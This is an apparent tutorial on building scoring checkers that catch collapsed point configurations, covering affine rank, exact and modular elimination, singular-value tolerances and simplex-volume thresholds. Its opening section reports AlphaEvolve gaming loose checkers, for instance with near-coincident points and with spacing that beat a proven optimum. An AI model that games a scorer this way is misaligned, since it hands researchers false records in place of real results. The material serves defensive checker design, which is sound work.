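# Detecting collapsed point configurations with rank, volume and general-position tests

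## What a collapsed configuration is and what it does to a score

A point configuration is a finite list of points in d-dimensional space. It has collapsed when its points, or some group of them that matters to the problem, coincide or lie in a flat of lower dimension than intended. A flat is a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. For example, four points that should form a tetrahedron have collapsed if they all lie in one plane.

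Geometers usually rule out collapsed configurations by requiring "distinct points" or "points in general position", which in the plane means that no three points share a line. Human readers often assume such a condition when a problem omits it. A program that scores submitted points applies only the conditions in its code, so when one is missing, some collapsed configurations score very well.

### Task, checker and search

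The goal of a construction problem is to find n points that do well by some measure, such as 11 points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. A program called the checker decides whether a submitted configuration is valid and computes its score. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a very small checker that receives a list of centres (x, y), rejects malformed output, computes a radius r and returns it as the score. The centres may come from a fixed pattern or a random search, because only the checker determines what counts as success.

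AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, is a well-documented example of a system that searches against a checker. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop around a database of programs. The system puts a parent program and some other past programs from the database in a prompt and asks a large language model for an edit. It applies the edit, scores the new program with a function the user wrote, and stores the program with its score, so that good programs become parents of later ones. For mathematical problems, the user's function tends to be short. To look for large graphs with some property, for example, the function runs the evolved code, tests whether the resulting graph has the property, and returns the size of the graph.

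Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They used what they call search mode when they wanted good constructions and did not need to understand how the program found them. In this mode, each evolved program is a search procedure that runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search that checks millions of candidates with little compute. Each new program starts from the best construction found so far and has to improve on it.

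A gap in the checker is more dangerous in search mode. Among millions of candidates, at least one is likely to exploit even an obscure gap, and once a collapsed configuration has the top score, later programs start from it.

Georgiev and colleagues ran into this kind of problem. They report that the optimizer sometimes drifted towards stable, trivial solutions, and they regard a checker that prevents this as key to finding anything new. They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the setup of a problem instead of genuine solutions. Their examples include checkers that test a global condition, such as positivity, only at sample points. This behaviour requires no intent, because the loop keeps whatever scores high. Wagner (2025), one of the co-authors, compared the system in the talk *Finding interesting mathematical objects with ML* to a thousand eager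 undergraduates who "zoom in on any idea that gets them a high score".

One case from the 67 shows how such a loophole can be discovered. The task was to trace the lowest possible density of triangles in a graph for each density of edges. The checker joined the submitted points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. Parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on such a part runs below the curve. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to exploit this and reached an area smaller than the true optimum. The optimum had already been proven, so the researchers could see at once that the score was impossible. On an open problem the optimum is unknown, so a false record can be mistaken for a discovery.

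In *math discovery at scale*, a blog post on the same experiments, Terence Tao (2025) mentions degenerate solutions and overly lenient scoring of approximate solutions as typical exploits. In one case, the system placed many points almost on top of one another. He adds that building a checker without such holes takes a good deal of human effort. Similarly, the project behind *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry, spent most of its time revising design choices until they matched the mathematical goal, and less on tuning the model.

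### Affine hull and affine dimension

The affine hull of a configuration is the smallest flat that contains all its points, and it lets us say precisely what has collapsed. For example, the affine hull of three beads on a taut wire is the whole straight line through the wire, however close together the beads sit. If the middle bead moves sideways off the line, the hull becomes the plane through the three beads. Adding a fourth bead above that plane makes the hull all of three-dimensional space.

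In symbols, the affine hull of points p₁, …, pₙ consists of all points

λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₙpₙ, with λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ = 1,

where the λ's are any real numbers. If they must also be non-negative, the same formula gives the convex hull, which in the plane is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The convex hull is always bounded, while the affine hull runs on for ever unless it is a single point. The two have the same dimension, so the convex hull of points in the plane has area zero exactly when the points all lie on one line (or all coincide).

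The affine dimension of a configuration, or affine rank, is the dimension of its affine hull (0 for a point, 1 for a line, 2 for a plane). For n points in d-dimensional space, it is at most d and at most n − 1, since two points span at most a line and three at most a plane. It is always an integer, so a tiny change in one point can change it by 1. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) have affine dimension 1, but moving the last point to (2, 0.000001) raises the dimension to 2.

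### Four kinds of collapse

A repeated point is the easiest kind of collapse to overlook. A configuration is a list, so the same coordinates can appear twice. For example, a list might contain the four corners of a unit square, with one corner listed a second time. The affine hull is still the plane and the convex hull still has area 1, so neither reveals the repeat. But the smallest distance between two entries is zero, and so is the area of every triangle that uses both copies. In the extreme case, all n entries coincide and the affine dimension is 0.

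In other submissions, the whole set is flat. Twenty points in space that all have height 3 lie in a single plane, so their affine dimension is at most 2 rather than the intended 3, and their convex hull has zero volume. The points may still be distinct and well spread out within the plane.

A set that spans the space can also contain a flat subset. The eight corners of a cube have affine dimension 3, and no three of them share a line. But of the 70 ways to choose four corners, 12 give coplanar points, six from the faces and six from diagonal cuts through the cube. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the task. The cube breaks a rule against four coplanar points 12 times, but it is a valid answer if the task only requires a solid with eight vertices.

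If a configuration of at least d + 1 points has a repeated point or is flat as a whole, it also has a flat subset, meaning d + 1 points in a common hyperplane (a flat of dimension d − 1). The converse is false. For example, the four corners of a cube's face lie in one plane, but the cube's eight corners are distinct and do not all lie in one plane.

A nearly collapsed configuration passes exact geometric tests. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 10⁻¹²) form a triangle with area 5 × 10⁻¹³, so their affine dimension is 2. A checker that treats every area below 10⁻⁹ as zero will class them as collinear, while a checker without such a threshold will accept them unless rounding error makes the computed area zero.

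### What collapse does to the score

A collapsed configuration can satisfy a constraint trivially. Suppose the task is to place 17 points in the plane so that no six of them form a convex hexagon. Szekeres and Peters proved that every set of 17 points in general position contains such a hexagon, so the task has no non-degenerate solution. But 17 points on a line contain no convex polygon, so a checker that only counts hexagons gives them zero, the best possible score.

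Collapse can also leave the score undefined. One version of the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points whose smallest triangle is as large as possible, divides the area of that triangle by the area of the convex hull. If all the points lie on a line, both areas are zero and the score is 0/0. Ordinary division in Python then stops with an error, while the numerical library NumPy normally issues a warning and returns NaN ("not a number"). Comparing NaN with a number using <, ≤, > or ≥ always gives false. A checker that accepts a submission only if its score is greater than the record will therefore reject the collapsed set, but one that rejects a submission only if its score is less than or equal to the record will accept it. Python's built-in `max` returns either NaN or the ordinary number, depending on which comes first in the list.

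In the version of the Heilbronn problem with a fixed region, the score is the smallest triangle area. Collapse is harmless here because a single repeated point or collinear triple reduces the score to zero, the worst possible value. A search for higher scores will move away from such configurations without any extra rule.

### Matching the test to the effect

Testing every submission for every kind of collapse wastes computing time and, for some problems, rejects the right answers. Georgiev and colleagues also tried the problem of maximizing the number of incidences between n points and m lines, where an incidence is a point that lies on a line. All known near-optimal constructions come from grids, which contain many collinear points, so a general-position test would reject all of them.

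A problem's own condition can also determine which collapsed configurations are allowed. Another of the 67 problems asks for a large subset of a square grid that contains no isosceles triangle, not even a flat one. It requires that no three distinct points a, b, c have the distance from a to b equal to the distance from b to c. The points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) fail because they are evenly spaced, but (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4) pass even though they are also collinear, so the checker should not include a separate collinearity test.

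When a collapsed configuration satisfies a constraint trivially, the test has to cover the same small groups of points as the constraint. Suppose the hexagon task has 16 points on a line and one point off it. The affine dimension is now 2, so the configuration passes a test of the whole set. But a convex polygon whose vertices are all true corners can use at most two points from the line, so the largest possible polygon is a triangle and the count of hexagons is still zero. Only a test of all 680 triples excludes every configuration of this sort.

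An undefined score calls for a narrower test. The checker must confirm that the denominator is not zero before dividing, and the right test depends on what the denominator measures. If it is the area of the convex hull, testing the affine dimension of the whole set is enough. If it is the smallest distance between two points, it is zero only when points repeat. Georgiev and colleagues worked on a problem of the second kind, minimising the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest. A flatness test is unnecessary there because points on a line are a legal answer. Sixteen evenly spaced points on a line have a ratio of 15, much worse than the ratio of about 3.59 that AlphaEvolve found for 16 points in the plane.

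With exact arithmetic, a collapse that makes the score zero needs no separate test, but other kinds of collapse still do. Take the problem of choosing n points on a sphere so that the polyhedron with those vertices has the greatest volume. If all the points lie in one plane, the volume is zero. But if only two points coincide, the n − 1 distinct points may still enclose a large volume, so you can't tell from the score that a vertex is missing. If the task requires exactly n distinct points, the checker has to compare the points separately.

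This effect also matters when deciding how to score a configuration that fails a test. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends graded penalties for broken constraints, because a nearly valid submission then scores better than one that is far from valid, which gives the search a direction to move in. A companion page, *Reward hacking prevention*, warns that the search may score higher by ignoring the constraint and taking the penalty. In the hexagon task, the collapsed set has a perfect count, so a small deduction for collinear triples could still leave it ahead of every valid configuration, and rejecting it outright is safer. The case for rejection is even stronger when the score is undefined, because there is no number to deduct a penalty from.

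## Affine rank: does the whole configuration span the space?

A configuration spans d-dimensional space when its affine rank is d. Standard linear algebra computes affine rank quickly, given the right matrix. A matrix with one row of coordinates per point can give the wrong answer, because its rank is the dimension of the smallest flat that contains the points and the origin. If the points span a plane that misses the origin, the matrix has rank 3 even though their affine rank is 2.

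The four points (−3, 1, 1), (0, 4, −2), (4, −2, 6) and (17, 1, 5), from the course notes *Lecture 4*, lie in one plane even though their coordinate matrix has rank 3. The fourth point equals −3 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 2 times the third, and these weights add up to 1, so it lies in the affine hull of the other three. A set of affine rank r has ordinary rank r + 1 if its affine hull does not contain the origin, a fact that *The Dynamics of Influence Systems* (2012) uses in one of its proofs. If the hull contains the origin, the two ranks are equal.

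### Two equivalent formulas

One remedy is to move the configuration so that its hull passes through the origin. Subtracting p₁ from every point does this, because p₁ itself lands on the origin. *Geometric interpretation of magnitude* (2025) writes the affine hull of a finite set in this form, as one of its points plus the span of the differences from that point. Hence

affine rank = rank of the matrix with rows p₂ − p₁, p₃ − p₁, …, pₙ − p₁.

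For the four points above, the differences from the first point are (3, 3, −3), (7, −3, 5) and (20, 0, 4). The third difference is twice the first plus twice the second, so the rank is 2.

Any other point would work as well as p₁. For example, p₃ − p₂ = (p₃ − p₁) − (p₂ − p₁), so the differences from p₂ are linear combinations of the differences from p₁, and vice versa. *Finite element method. Detailed proofs to be formalized in Coq* (2024), which prepares proofs for checking by computer, includes a lemma to this effect for affinely independent points (points none of which lies in the affine hull of the others).

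The second formula appends a 1 to each point and uses the matrix with rows (p₁, 1), …, (pₙ, 1):

affine rank = rank of this larger matrix − 1.

We can see why by subtracting the first row from every other row, which leaves the rank unchanged. The other rows now hold the differences followed by a 0, while the first row still ends in 1. No combination of rows ending in 0 can produce a row ending in 1, so the first row adds exactly 1 to the rank of the differences. The lecture notes *Convex Polytopes* prove the same formula and remark that any non-zero constant works in place of the 1. With d + 1 points the larger matrix is square, and its determinant gives the volume of a simplex, which the next section covers.

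Some authors use "affine rank" for the rank of the larger matrix, without subtracting 1. The documentation of *affineGeometry* in the algebra system Macaulay2 similarly assigns rank n + 1 to a space of dimension n. By contrast, the function *skspatial.objects.Points.affine_rank* in the Python geometry library scikit-spatial returns the dimension itself. The extra 1 in the first convention comes from counting points instead of directions. Linderoth (2005), in the integer programming course *IE418*, says a polyhedron has dimension k when it contains a maximum of k + 1 affinely independent points.

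Mixing the two conventions can make a checker accept the collapsed configurations it is meant to reject. Suppose a task in space requires "affine rank at least 3" and the checker computes the rank of the larger matrix without subtracting 1. The four coplanar points have rank 3 by that count, so they pass, and so does any other set that spans a plane.

### Exact rank for integer coordinates

Gaussian elimination finds the rank of a matrix by choosing a non-zero entry, called a pivot, and using its row to clear the entries below it. It then repeats this on the smaller block that remains, and the total number of pivots is the rank. Ordinary elimination divides by the pivots, so a matrix of integers fills with fractions such as 7/3, which floating-point arithmetic has to round. A zero that should end the calculation may then come out as 10⁻¹⁷.

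Bareiss (1966), in *Multistep Integer-Preserving Gaussian Elimination*, described a way to stay within the integers. Each step replaces an entry below and to the right of the pivot by

(pivot × entry − entry in the pivot's column × entry in the pivot's row) ÷ previous pivot,

where the first step divides by 1. The division never leaves a remainder.

The three differences from before are (3, 3, −3), (7, −3, 5) and (20, 0, 4), and the first pivot is the 3 in the top-left corner. The second row becomes (−30, 36), since 3 × (−3) − 7 × 3 = −30 and 3 × 5 − 7 × (−3) = 36. The third row becomes (−60, 72). The next pivot is −30, and the last entry becomes ((−30) × 72 − (−60) × 36) ÷ 3 = 0. There is no third pivot, so the rank is 2 and the four points are coplanar. No step requires rounding.

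If we add a fifth point, (−2, 1, 1), its difference from the first point is (1, 0, 0), which becomes (−3, 3) in the first step. The second step gives ((−30) × 3 − (−3) × 36) ÷ 3 = 18 ÷ 3 = 6. This is nonzero, so it is a third pivot and the five points span the space.

The division is exact because every intermediate entry is a minor of the original matrix (the determinant of a square submatrix), and the determinant of an integer matrix is an integer. For example, the 6 is the determinant of the matrix with rows (3, 3, −3), (7, −3, 5) and (1, 0, 0).

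The division also keeps the numbers small. Without it, the number of digits roughly doubles at each step. When the division is used, every entry is limited by Hadamard's inequality, by which a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of its rows. For points in three dimensions, if no coordinate of a difference exceeds a million, no row is longer than √3 × 10⁶ and no entry exceeds about 5.2 × 10¹⁸. That just fits in a signed 64-bit integer, but the number before the division can be up to a million times larger, which does not fit. NumPy's 64-bit integer arrays wrap around without an error, so an exact rank test should use Python's own integers, which grow as needed.

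If a pivot position holds a zero, the program swaps in a lower row with a non-zero entry in that column. If no such row exists, Bareiss declares the matrix singular, because he wanted determinants and solutions of linear systems. A rank calculation instead moves to the next column and keeps the last pivot as its divisor.

By Bareiss's count, large matrices need about twice as many multiplications as with ordinary elimination, or one and a half times as many if the program clears two columns at once. The difference doesn't matter much for a typical checker, because in three dimensions there are at most three pivots, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of points. Coordinates with finitely many decimals must first all be multiplied by the same power of ten, which turns them into integers without changing the affine rank.

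### Rank modulo a prime

Elimination takes less computation when it is done modulo a prime p, with every integer replaced by its remainder on division by p. No number then exceeds p − 1 between steps, however large the matrix is.

Full rank modulo p proves full rank over the rationals. A matrix has rank at least r exactly when some r × r minor is non-zero. If a minor is non-zero modulo p, the true minor is not a multiple of p, so it cannot be zero. By the same argument, the rank modulo p never exceeds the true rank.

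A rank deficit modulo p does not prove that the true rank is deficient, because a non-zero minor may be a multiple of p. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and p has determinant p, so its true rank is 2, but modulo p the second row becomes zero and the rank falls to 1. The corresponding configuration is (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, p). With p = 7, these points form a triangle of area 3.5, but modulo 7 the third point coincides with the first.

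Small primes produce such false alarms easily. The 3 × 3 minors of the five-point example above are 0, 6, 12 and −12, all multiples of 6, so the rank drops to 2 modulo 2 and modulo 3. The rank is 3 modulo 5, which proves that the true rank is 3.

Rank deficits modulo several primes can still prove together that points in space lie in a plane. Suppose again that no coordinate of a difference exceeds a million in absolute value, so that no 3 × 3 minor exceeds 5.2 × 10¹⁸ in absolute value. If the rank is deficient modulo three different primes, each above 10⁹, then every 3 × 3 minor is divisible by all three primes and therefore by their product, which is more than 10²⁷. The only multiple of that product within the bound is zero, so every minor is zero and the points lie in a plane.

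In three dimensions, direct elimination is so fast that working modulo a prime saves little time. It saves more in high dimensions, where the exact entries run to hundreds of digits. A checker can first compute the rank modulo one large prime and accept at once if the rank is full. It needs the longer calculation only if the rank falls short. For huge determinants, Beichl and Sullivan (2000), in *Determining the Determinant*, suggest Bareiss's method along with the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers an integer from its remainders modulo several primes.

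### Singular values and the nearest flat configuration

Most optimizers submit floating-point numbers, so points that should lie on a tilted plane usually miss it by a rounding error. Their exact rank is then 3, which is not very informative. The distance from the submitted configuration to the nearest flat one is more useful.

The affine rank of the points p₁, …, pₙ is the rank of the matrix X with rows p₁ − c, …, pₙ − c, where the centroid c is the average of the points. The centroid lies in the affine hull because it is a combination of the points with weights 1/n, which add up to 1, so X has the same rank as the matrix of differences from p₁.

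Let u be a unit vector perpendicular to a hyperplane through the centroid c. The distance from pᵢ to the hyperplane is |(pᵢ − c) · u|, so the squared distances add up to |Xu|². If the singular values of X are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d ≥ 0, the largest value of this sum over all u is σ₁² and the smallest is σ_d². Therefore σ_d² is the sum of squared distances from the points to the best-fitting hyperplane through c.

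No other hyperplane fits better. Once u is fixed, only the hyperplane's position along u can change, and the sum of squared deviations is smallest when the hyperplane passes through the mean, c. This is why the points are centred. The differences from p₁ have the same rank, but their smallest singular value measures the fit of hyperplanes that pass through p₁, so it can change if the submission reorders its points. The matrix with appended 1s has a similar defect, since its singular values mix distances with the arbitrary constant 1.

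The link between singular values and the nearest flat configuration comes from psychology. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, took a table of many people's test scores and looked for the closest table of rank r, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes to the entries. Their solution keeps the r largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. The squared distance between the two tables is then the sum of the squares of the discarded values.

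When r = d − 1, applying the theorem to X discards only σ_d, so the nearest rank-deficient matrix is at distance exactly σ_d. Projecting every point perpendicularly onto the best-fitting hyperplane produces this matrix. Any flattening of the configuration must move the points by at least σ_d in total, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared distances moved.

If each of the nd coordinates may be wrong by up to δ, the true configuration lies within δ√(nd) of the submitted one. If σ_d is larger than δ√(nd), no flat configuration is close enough to be the true one, so the true points must span the space. Otherwise, they may or may not span it.

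### How small counts as zero

Numerical software turns singular values into a rank by counting those above a tolerance. By default, NumPy's *linalg.matrix_rank* uses

tolerance = σ₁ × (the larger dimension of the matrix) × ε,

where ε is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for double-precision numbers. The function does not centre its input, so a checker has to subtract the centroid first.

This default assumes that the only error comes from computing the singular values. If one column of the stored matrix is an exact combination of others, the computed σ_d will typically be a tiny positive number instead of zero, and the tolerance is meant to count it as zero. An earlier default left out the factor for matrix size and was too small. Brett (2012), in *Matrix rank default tolerance*, tested it on random 40 × 10 matrices whose first column was the sum of the second and third, and NumPy reported full rank for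 about 8 per cent of them.

The default tolerance does not account for errors already in the coordinates. For data with larger uncertainties, the documentation recommends a tolerance close to the uncertainty. scikit-spatial passes its options to the same NumPy function, so it also uses NumPy's default when the user sets no tolerance.

Ten points almost in a plane show how much this choice can matter. Place them on a 5 × 2 grid, with x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and y = 0 or 2, and let h = 10⁻⁶. In the row y = 0 the heights z are h, −h, 0, −h, h, and in the row y = 2 they are −h, h, 0, h, −h. The centroid is (2, 1, 0). With this pattern of heights the three axes do not interact, so each singular value is the square root of the sum of squared deviations along one axis:

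| Axis | Sum of squared deviations | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| x | 20 | 4.47 |
| y | 10 | 3.16 |
| z | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 2.83 × 10⁻⁶ |

The best-fitting plane is z = 0, and every point lies within a millionth of it. NumPy's default tolerance for this matrix is 4.47 × 10 × 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁴. The smallest singular value is almost 300 million times larger, so NumPy returns rank 3. It would return rank 2 by default only if h were about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ or smaller.

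Rank 3 is correct if the heights are exact. If the coordinates are only accurate to five decimal places, then δ = 5 × 10⁻⁶. With 30 coordinates, δ√(nd) is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the smallest singular value. A tolerance of that size gives rank 2, and the points may well be coplanar. The checker's author has to know where the coordinates come from to decide which rank is right, because the matrix doesn't include their accuracy.

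### Scaling and stretching

With a fixed tolerance, the computed rank also depends on the units. The eight corners of a cube with side 10⁻⁶ have three equal singular values of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ would give an affine rank of 0 instead of 3. Dividing by the largest singular value fixes this. The ratio σ_d/σ₁ is 1 for a cube of any size, and moving or rotating the points doesn't change it. NumPy's default tolerance is proportional to σ₁, so it is in effect a threshold on this ratio.

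Stretching one axis changes the ratio but not the affine rank or which sets of four points are coplanar. For the ten points above, the ratio is about 6.3 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying every z-coordinate by a million makes the heights 1, −1 and 0, which raises the smallest singular value to 2.83 and the ratio to 0.63. The affine rank is 3 both before and after the stretch.

Whether a low ratio should count against a submission therefore depends on the score. If the score involves actual distances, a set squeezed to within a millionth of a plane may be a real near-collapse. Other scores are unchanged by stretching, such as the smallest triangle area divided by the area of the convex hull, because a stretch multiplies both areas by the same factor. For these scores, a threshold on the ratio would reject one configuration and accept a stretched copy with the same score. Replacing the ratio with a formula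 that is unchanged by stretching would not solve this, because any configuration that spans the space can be squeezed along one axis until it is as close to flat as you like without changing the formula's value.

### Nine coplanar points and one above them

The smallest singular value can be well above zero even when most of the points lie in one plane. One example is the nine points of the plane z = 0 whose x and y are each −1, 0 or 1, together with the point (0, 0, 1). The centroid is (0, 0, 0.1). The squared deviations add up to 6 along x, 6 along y and 9 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.9 along z, so the singular values are 2.45, 2.45 and 0.95. The ratio of the smallest to the largest is 0.39, so the affine rank is 3 under any reasonable tolerance.

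Yet nine of the ten points are coplanar. Of the 210 ways to choose four points, 126 use only points from the plane. Another 8 combine the top point with three grid points on a line, which makes 134 coplanar groups. A task that forbids four coplanar points would have to reject this configuration, but a rank test accepts it. No choice of tolerance can reliably separate it from valid answers. Raising the top point to height 2 doubles the smallest singular value, σ₃, so if a checker penalizes a small σ₃, a search can avoid the penalty by raising only one point.

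An affine rank of d means that at least one group of d + 1 points forms a simplex with non-zero volume. Other groups may still form simplices with zero volume, and some points may be repeated.

Full rank guarantees more when a configuration has exactly d + 1 points, because the only group of d + 1 points to check is the whole configuration. The points must then be affinely independent, and so must every subset of them, as *Finite element method. Detailed proofs to be formalized in Coq* records. For example, four points in space with affine rank 3 must be distinct, and no three of them can lie on a line.

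If the exact affine rank is below d, the whole configuration lies in one hyperplane, regardless of the number of points.

For larger configurations, the checker can partly fix this by repeating the rank test n times, leaving out a different point each time. This catches the nine-plus-one example, because the rank falls to 2 without the top point. But if one grid point also moves up off the plane, the configuration passes all n tests, even though eight of its points are still coplanar and contain 70 flat groups of four. To exclude every flat group of four, the checker has to test each group separately.

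## Simplex volume, determinants and the choice of a threshold

A single determinant shows whether d + 1 points in d-dimensional space lie in one hyperplane. Its absolute value is proportional to the volume of the simplex formed by their convex hull (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three). The checker only has to compare this volume with zero if the coordinates are exact, but rounded coordinates require a threshold, and a badly chosen one rejects good configurations or accepts flat ones.

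### From determinant to volume

Call the vertices p₀, p₁, …, p_d and let v₁ = p₁ − p₀, …, v_d = p_d − p₀ be the edges that leave p₀. Then

volume = |det(v₁, …, v_d)| ÷ d!, where d! = 1 × 2 × … × d.

Dillon (2026), in *Small lattice polytopes have few vertices*, derives this from the volume of a cone. Suppose a cone or pyramid in d dimensions has height h and a base of size B. A slice parallel to the base, a fraction t of the way from the tip to the base, is a copy of the base scaled by t, so its size is t^(d−1) × B. Integrating over the slices gives a volume of hB/d, which is half of base times height in the plane and a third in space.

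A d-dimensional simplex is a pyramid whose base is a simplex of one dimension less, so its volume is base times height divided by d. The slanted box with the same edges at one vertex has volume base times height. A triangle is therefore half of its parallelogram, a tetrahedron is a third of a half, or one sixth, of its box, and in d dimensions the fraction is 1/d!.

The box with edges v₁, …, v_d has volume |det(v₁, …, v_d)|. Adding a multiple of one edge to another shears the box, which changes neither its volume nor the determinant. Repeating this step with suitable multiples makes all the edges perpendicular, and then the volume and the absolute value of the determinant both equal the product of the edge lengths.

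For the triangle (1, 1), (4, 2), (2, 5), the edges from the first point are (3, 1) and (1, 4). The determinant is 3 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 11, so the area is 5.5.

Four of the five points from the elimination example form a tetrahedron: (−3, 1, 1), (0, 4, −2), (4, −2, 6) and (−2, 1, 1). The edges from the first point are (3, 3, −3), (7, −3, 5) and (1, 0, 0). Elimination gave their determinant as 6, so the volume is 6/6 = 1.

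Swapping two vertices reverses the sign of the determinant. In the plane, the determinant is positive when the three points run counterclockwise and negative when they run clockwise. *From Global Optimization to Exact Coordinates* (Sudermann-Merx, 2026) uses this fact to simplify an optimization model. A checker that omits the absolute value and rejects every determinant below a threshold will reject valid clockwise triangles.

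### Simplices in a larger space, and input given as distances

Some tasks in space forbid three points on a line but allow four in a plane. The relevant volume is then the area of a triangle in three dimensions, whose two edges form a 2 × 3 matrix with no determinant. The Gram determinant solves this. *Perfect Forms and Torsion Bounds in Algebraic K-Theory* (2026) gives the formula for a k-dimensional simplex in a space of higher dimension:

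volume = √(det G) ÷ k!,

where G is the k × k matrix of dot products vᵢ · vⱼ.

For the first three points of the tetrahedron above, the edges are (3, 3, −3) and (7, −3, 5). Their squared lengths are 27 and 83, and their dot product is −3. Hence det G = 27 × 83 − 9 = 2232, and the area is ½√2232, or about 23.6. The tetrahedron's volume, 1, is a third of this area times the height, so the fourth vertex is only about 0.127 above the plane of the other three.

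The Gram determinant of a simplex's edge vectors from one vertex is the square of the volume of the box they span, so a threshold on that volume has to be squared before it is applied to the determinant. For example, a triangle of area 10⁻⁶ spans a parallelogram of area 2 × 10⁻⁶, so its Gram determinant is 4 × 10⁻¹².

If a submission lists distances instead of coordinates, the checker can use the Cayley–Menger determinant, which *An even more straightforward proof of Descartes's circle theorem* (2022) traces to Arthur Cayley in 1841. Its matrix C holds the squared distances between the vertices, with an extra row and column of 1s and a 0 in the corner. For a triangle with sides a, b and c, the rows are

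(0, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, c², b²), (1, c², 0, a²), (1, b², a², 0).

*Square-densities, and volume forms* (2020) gives the squared volume of a k-dimensional simplex as −(−2)^(−k) × (k!)⁻² × det C, so det C is −16 × area² for a triangle and 288 × volume² for a tetrahedron.

A triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has area 6 and determinant −576. Sides 1, 1 and 2 give a determinant of zero, because the three points lie on a line. Sides 1, 1 and 3 give +45, which would require a negative squared area, so no such triangle exists. A checker that takes the absolute value before taking the square root would return an area of about 1.68 for these lengths.

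D'Andrea and Sombra point out in *The Cayley-Menger determinant is irreducible for n ≥ 3* that the determinant can help decide whether a list of distances belongs to a real simplex. In three dimensions, checking the triangle inequality on every face isn't enough. Suppose the base is an equilateral triangle with side 1 and the fourth point must be 0.55 from each corner. Every face satisfies the triangle inequality, but the centre of the base is already 0.577 from the corners, so no point is close enough to all three. The determinant is −0.185, but it would be positive for a real tetrahedron.

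*Generalization of Sabitov's Theorem to Polyhedra of Arbitrary Dimensions* (2012) states that the Cayley–Menger determinant of any d + 2 points in d-dimensional space is zero. A distance table for points in three-dimensional space must therefore give zero for every group of five. If it gives a non-zero value for every group of four, no four of the points are coplanar.

### The gap for integer coordinates

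If all coordinates are integers, the determinant is an integer, so a non-zero determinant has an absolute value of at least 1. A triangle that isn't flat therefore has area at least 1/2, a tetrahedron has volume at least 1/6, and a d-dimensional simplex has volume at least 1/d!. The checker can compare the determinant directly with zero, without a threshold.

The bound is the best possible, since the triangle (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) has determinant 1. *Two families of Hermite normal form simplices* (2026) uses the standard term "unimodular" for integer simplices whose determinant is ±1. Such simplices can be very thin. The triangle (0, 0), (999, 1), (1000, 1) also has a determinant of absolute value 1, and its three points are not collinear, but its smallest height is only about 0.001.

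If the coordinates are fractions with a known denominator, there is still a gap between zero and the smallest non-zero determinant, but it is smaller than for integers. If every coordinate is a multiple of 1/q, multiplying them all by q gives integers and multiplies the determinant by q^d. A non-zero determinant is therefore at least 1/q^d in absolute value, and the volume of a non-flat simplex is at least 1/(d! × q^d). For coordinates with six decimals, q is a million, so the smallest possible non-zero area in the plane is 5 × 10⁻¹³ and the smallest possible non-zero volume in space is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹. The checker can avoid using such a small threshold by multiplying the coordinates by q and testing whether the resulting integer determinant is zero.

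The two axes may also have different denominators. Sudermann-Merx starts from a classical construction for the Heilbronn problem, the points (i, i²) for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1, no three of which are collinear. Dividing the x-coordinates by n and the y-coordinates by n² fits them into the unit square and divides every area by n³, so each triangle has area at least 1/(2n³). The smallest triangles, formed by three consecutive points, have area exactly 1/n³. With 2,000 points, that area is 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a checker that treats areas below 10⁻⁹ as zero would reject the construction.

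Floating-point numbers are also fractions, with powers of two as denominators, but the gap between zero and the smallest non-zero determinant is too small to be of much use. Python's `random()` returns multiples of 2⁻⁵³, so the smallest possible non-zero determinant in the plane is 2⁻¹⁰⁶, or about 10⁻³², which is far smaller than the rounding errors in an ordinary calculation.

### Why a fixed volume threshold misleads

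When coordinates are approximate, the checker has to decide which volumes are too small. A fixed threshold is a poor choice because volume in d dimensions scales as length to the power d. Halving all lengths divides an area by 4, a three-dimensional volume by 8 and a ten-dimensional volume by 1,024.

The simplex in ten dimensions with one vertex at the origin and the others at distance 0.1 along the ten axes has determinant 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ and volume 10⁻¹⁰/10!, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. It would count as flat under a volume threshold of 10⁻¹², even though it has the same shape as the standard simplex with edges of length 1 along the axes.

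Because of the factor 1/d!, a fixed volume threshold can fail even when the simplex has not been shrunk. Among d-dimensional simplices with diameter 1 (the largest distance between two vertices), the regular one has the greatest volume. *On solid angles and simplex shape measures* (Licht, 2026) gives this volume as √((d + 1)/2^d) ÷ d!, which is 0.43 in two dimensions, 0.12 in three and 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ in ten. A threshold of 10⁻⁷ would therefore reject every ten-dimensional simplex of diameter 1 or less.

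Large units cause the opposite error. A triangle with a base of 10⁶ and a height of 10⁻⁶ has area 0.5 and passes any ordinary threshold.

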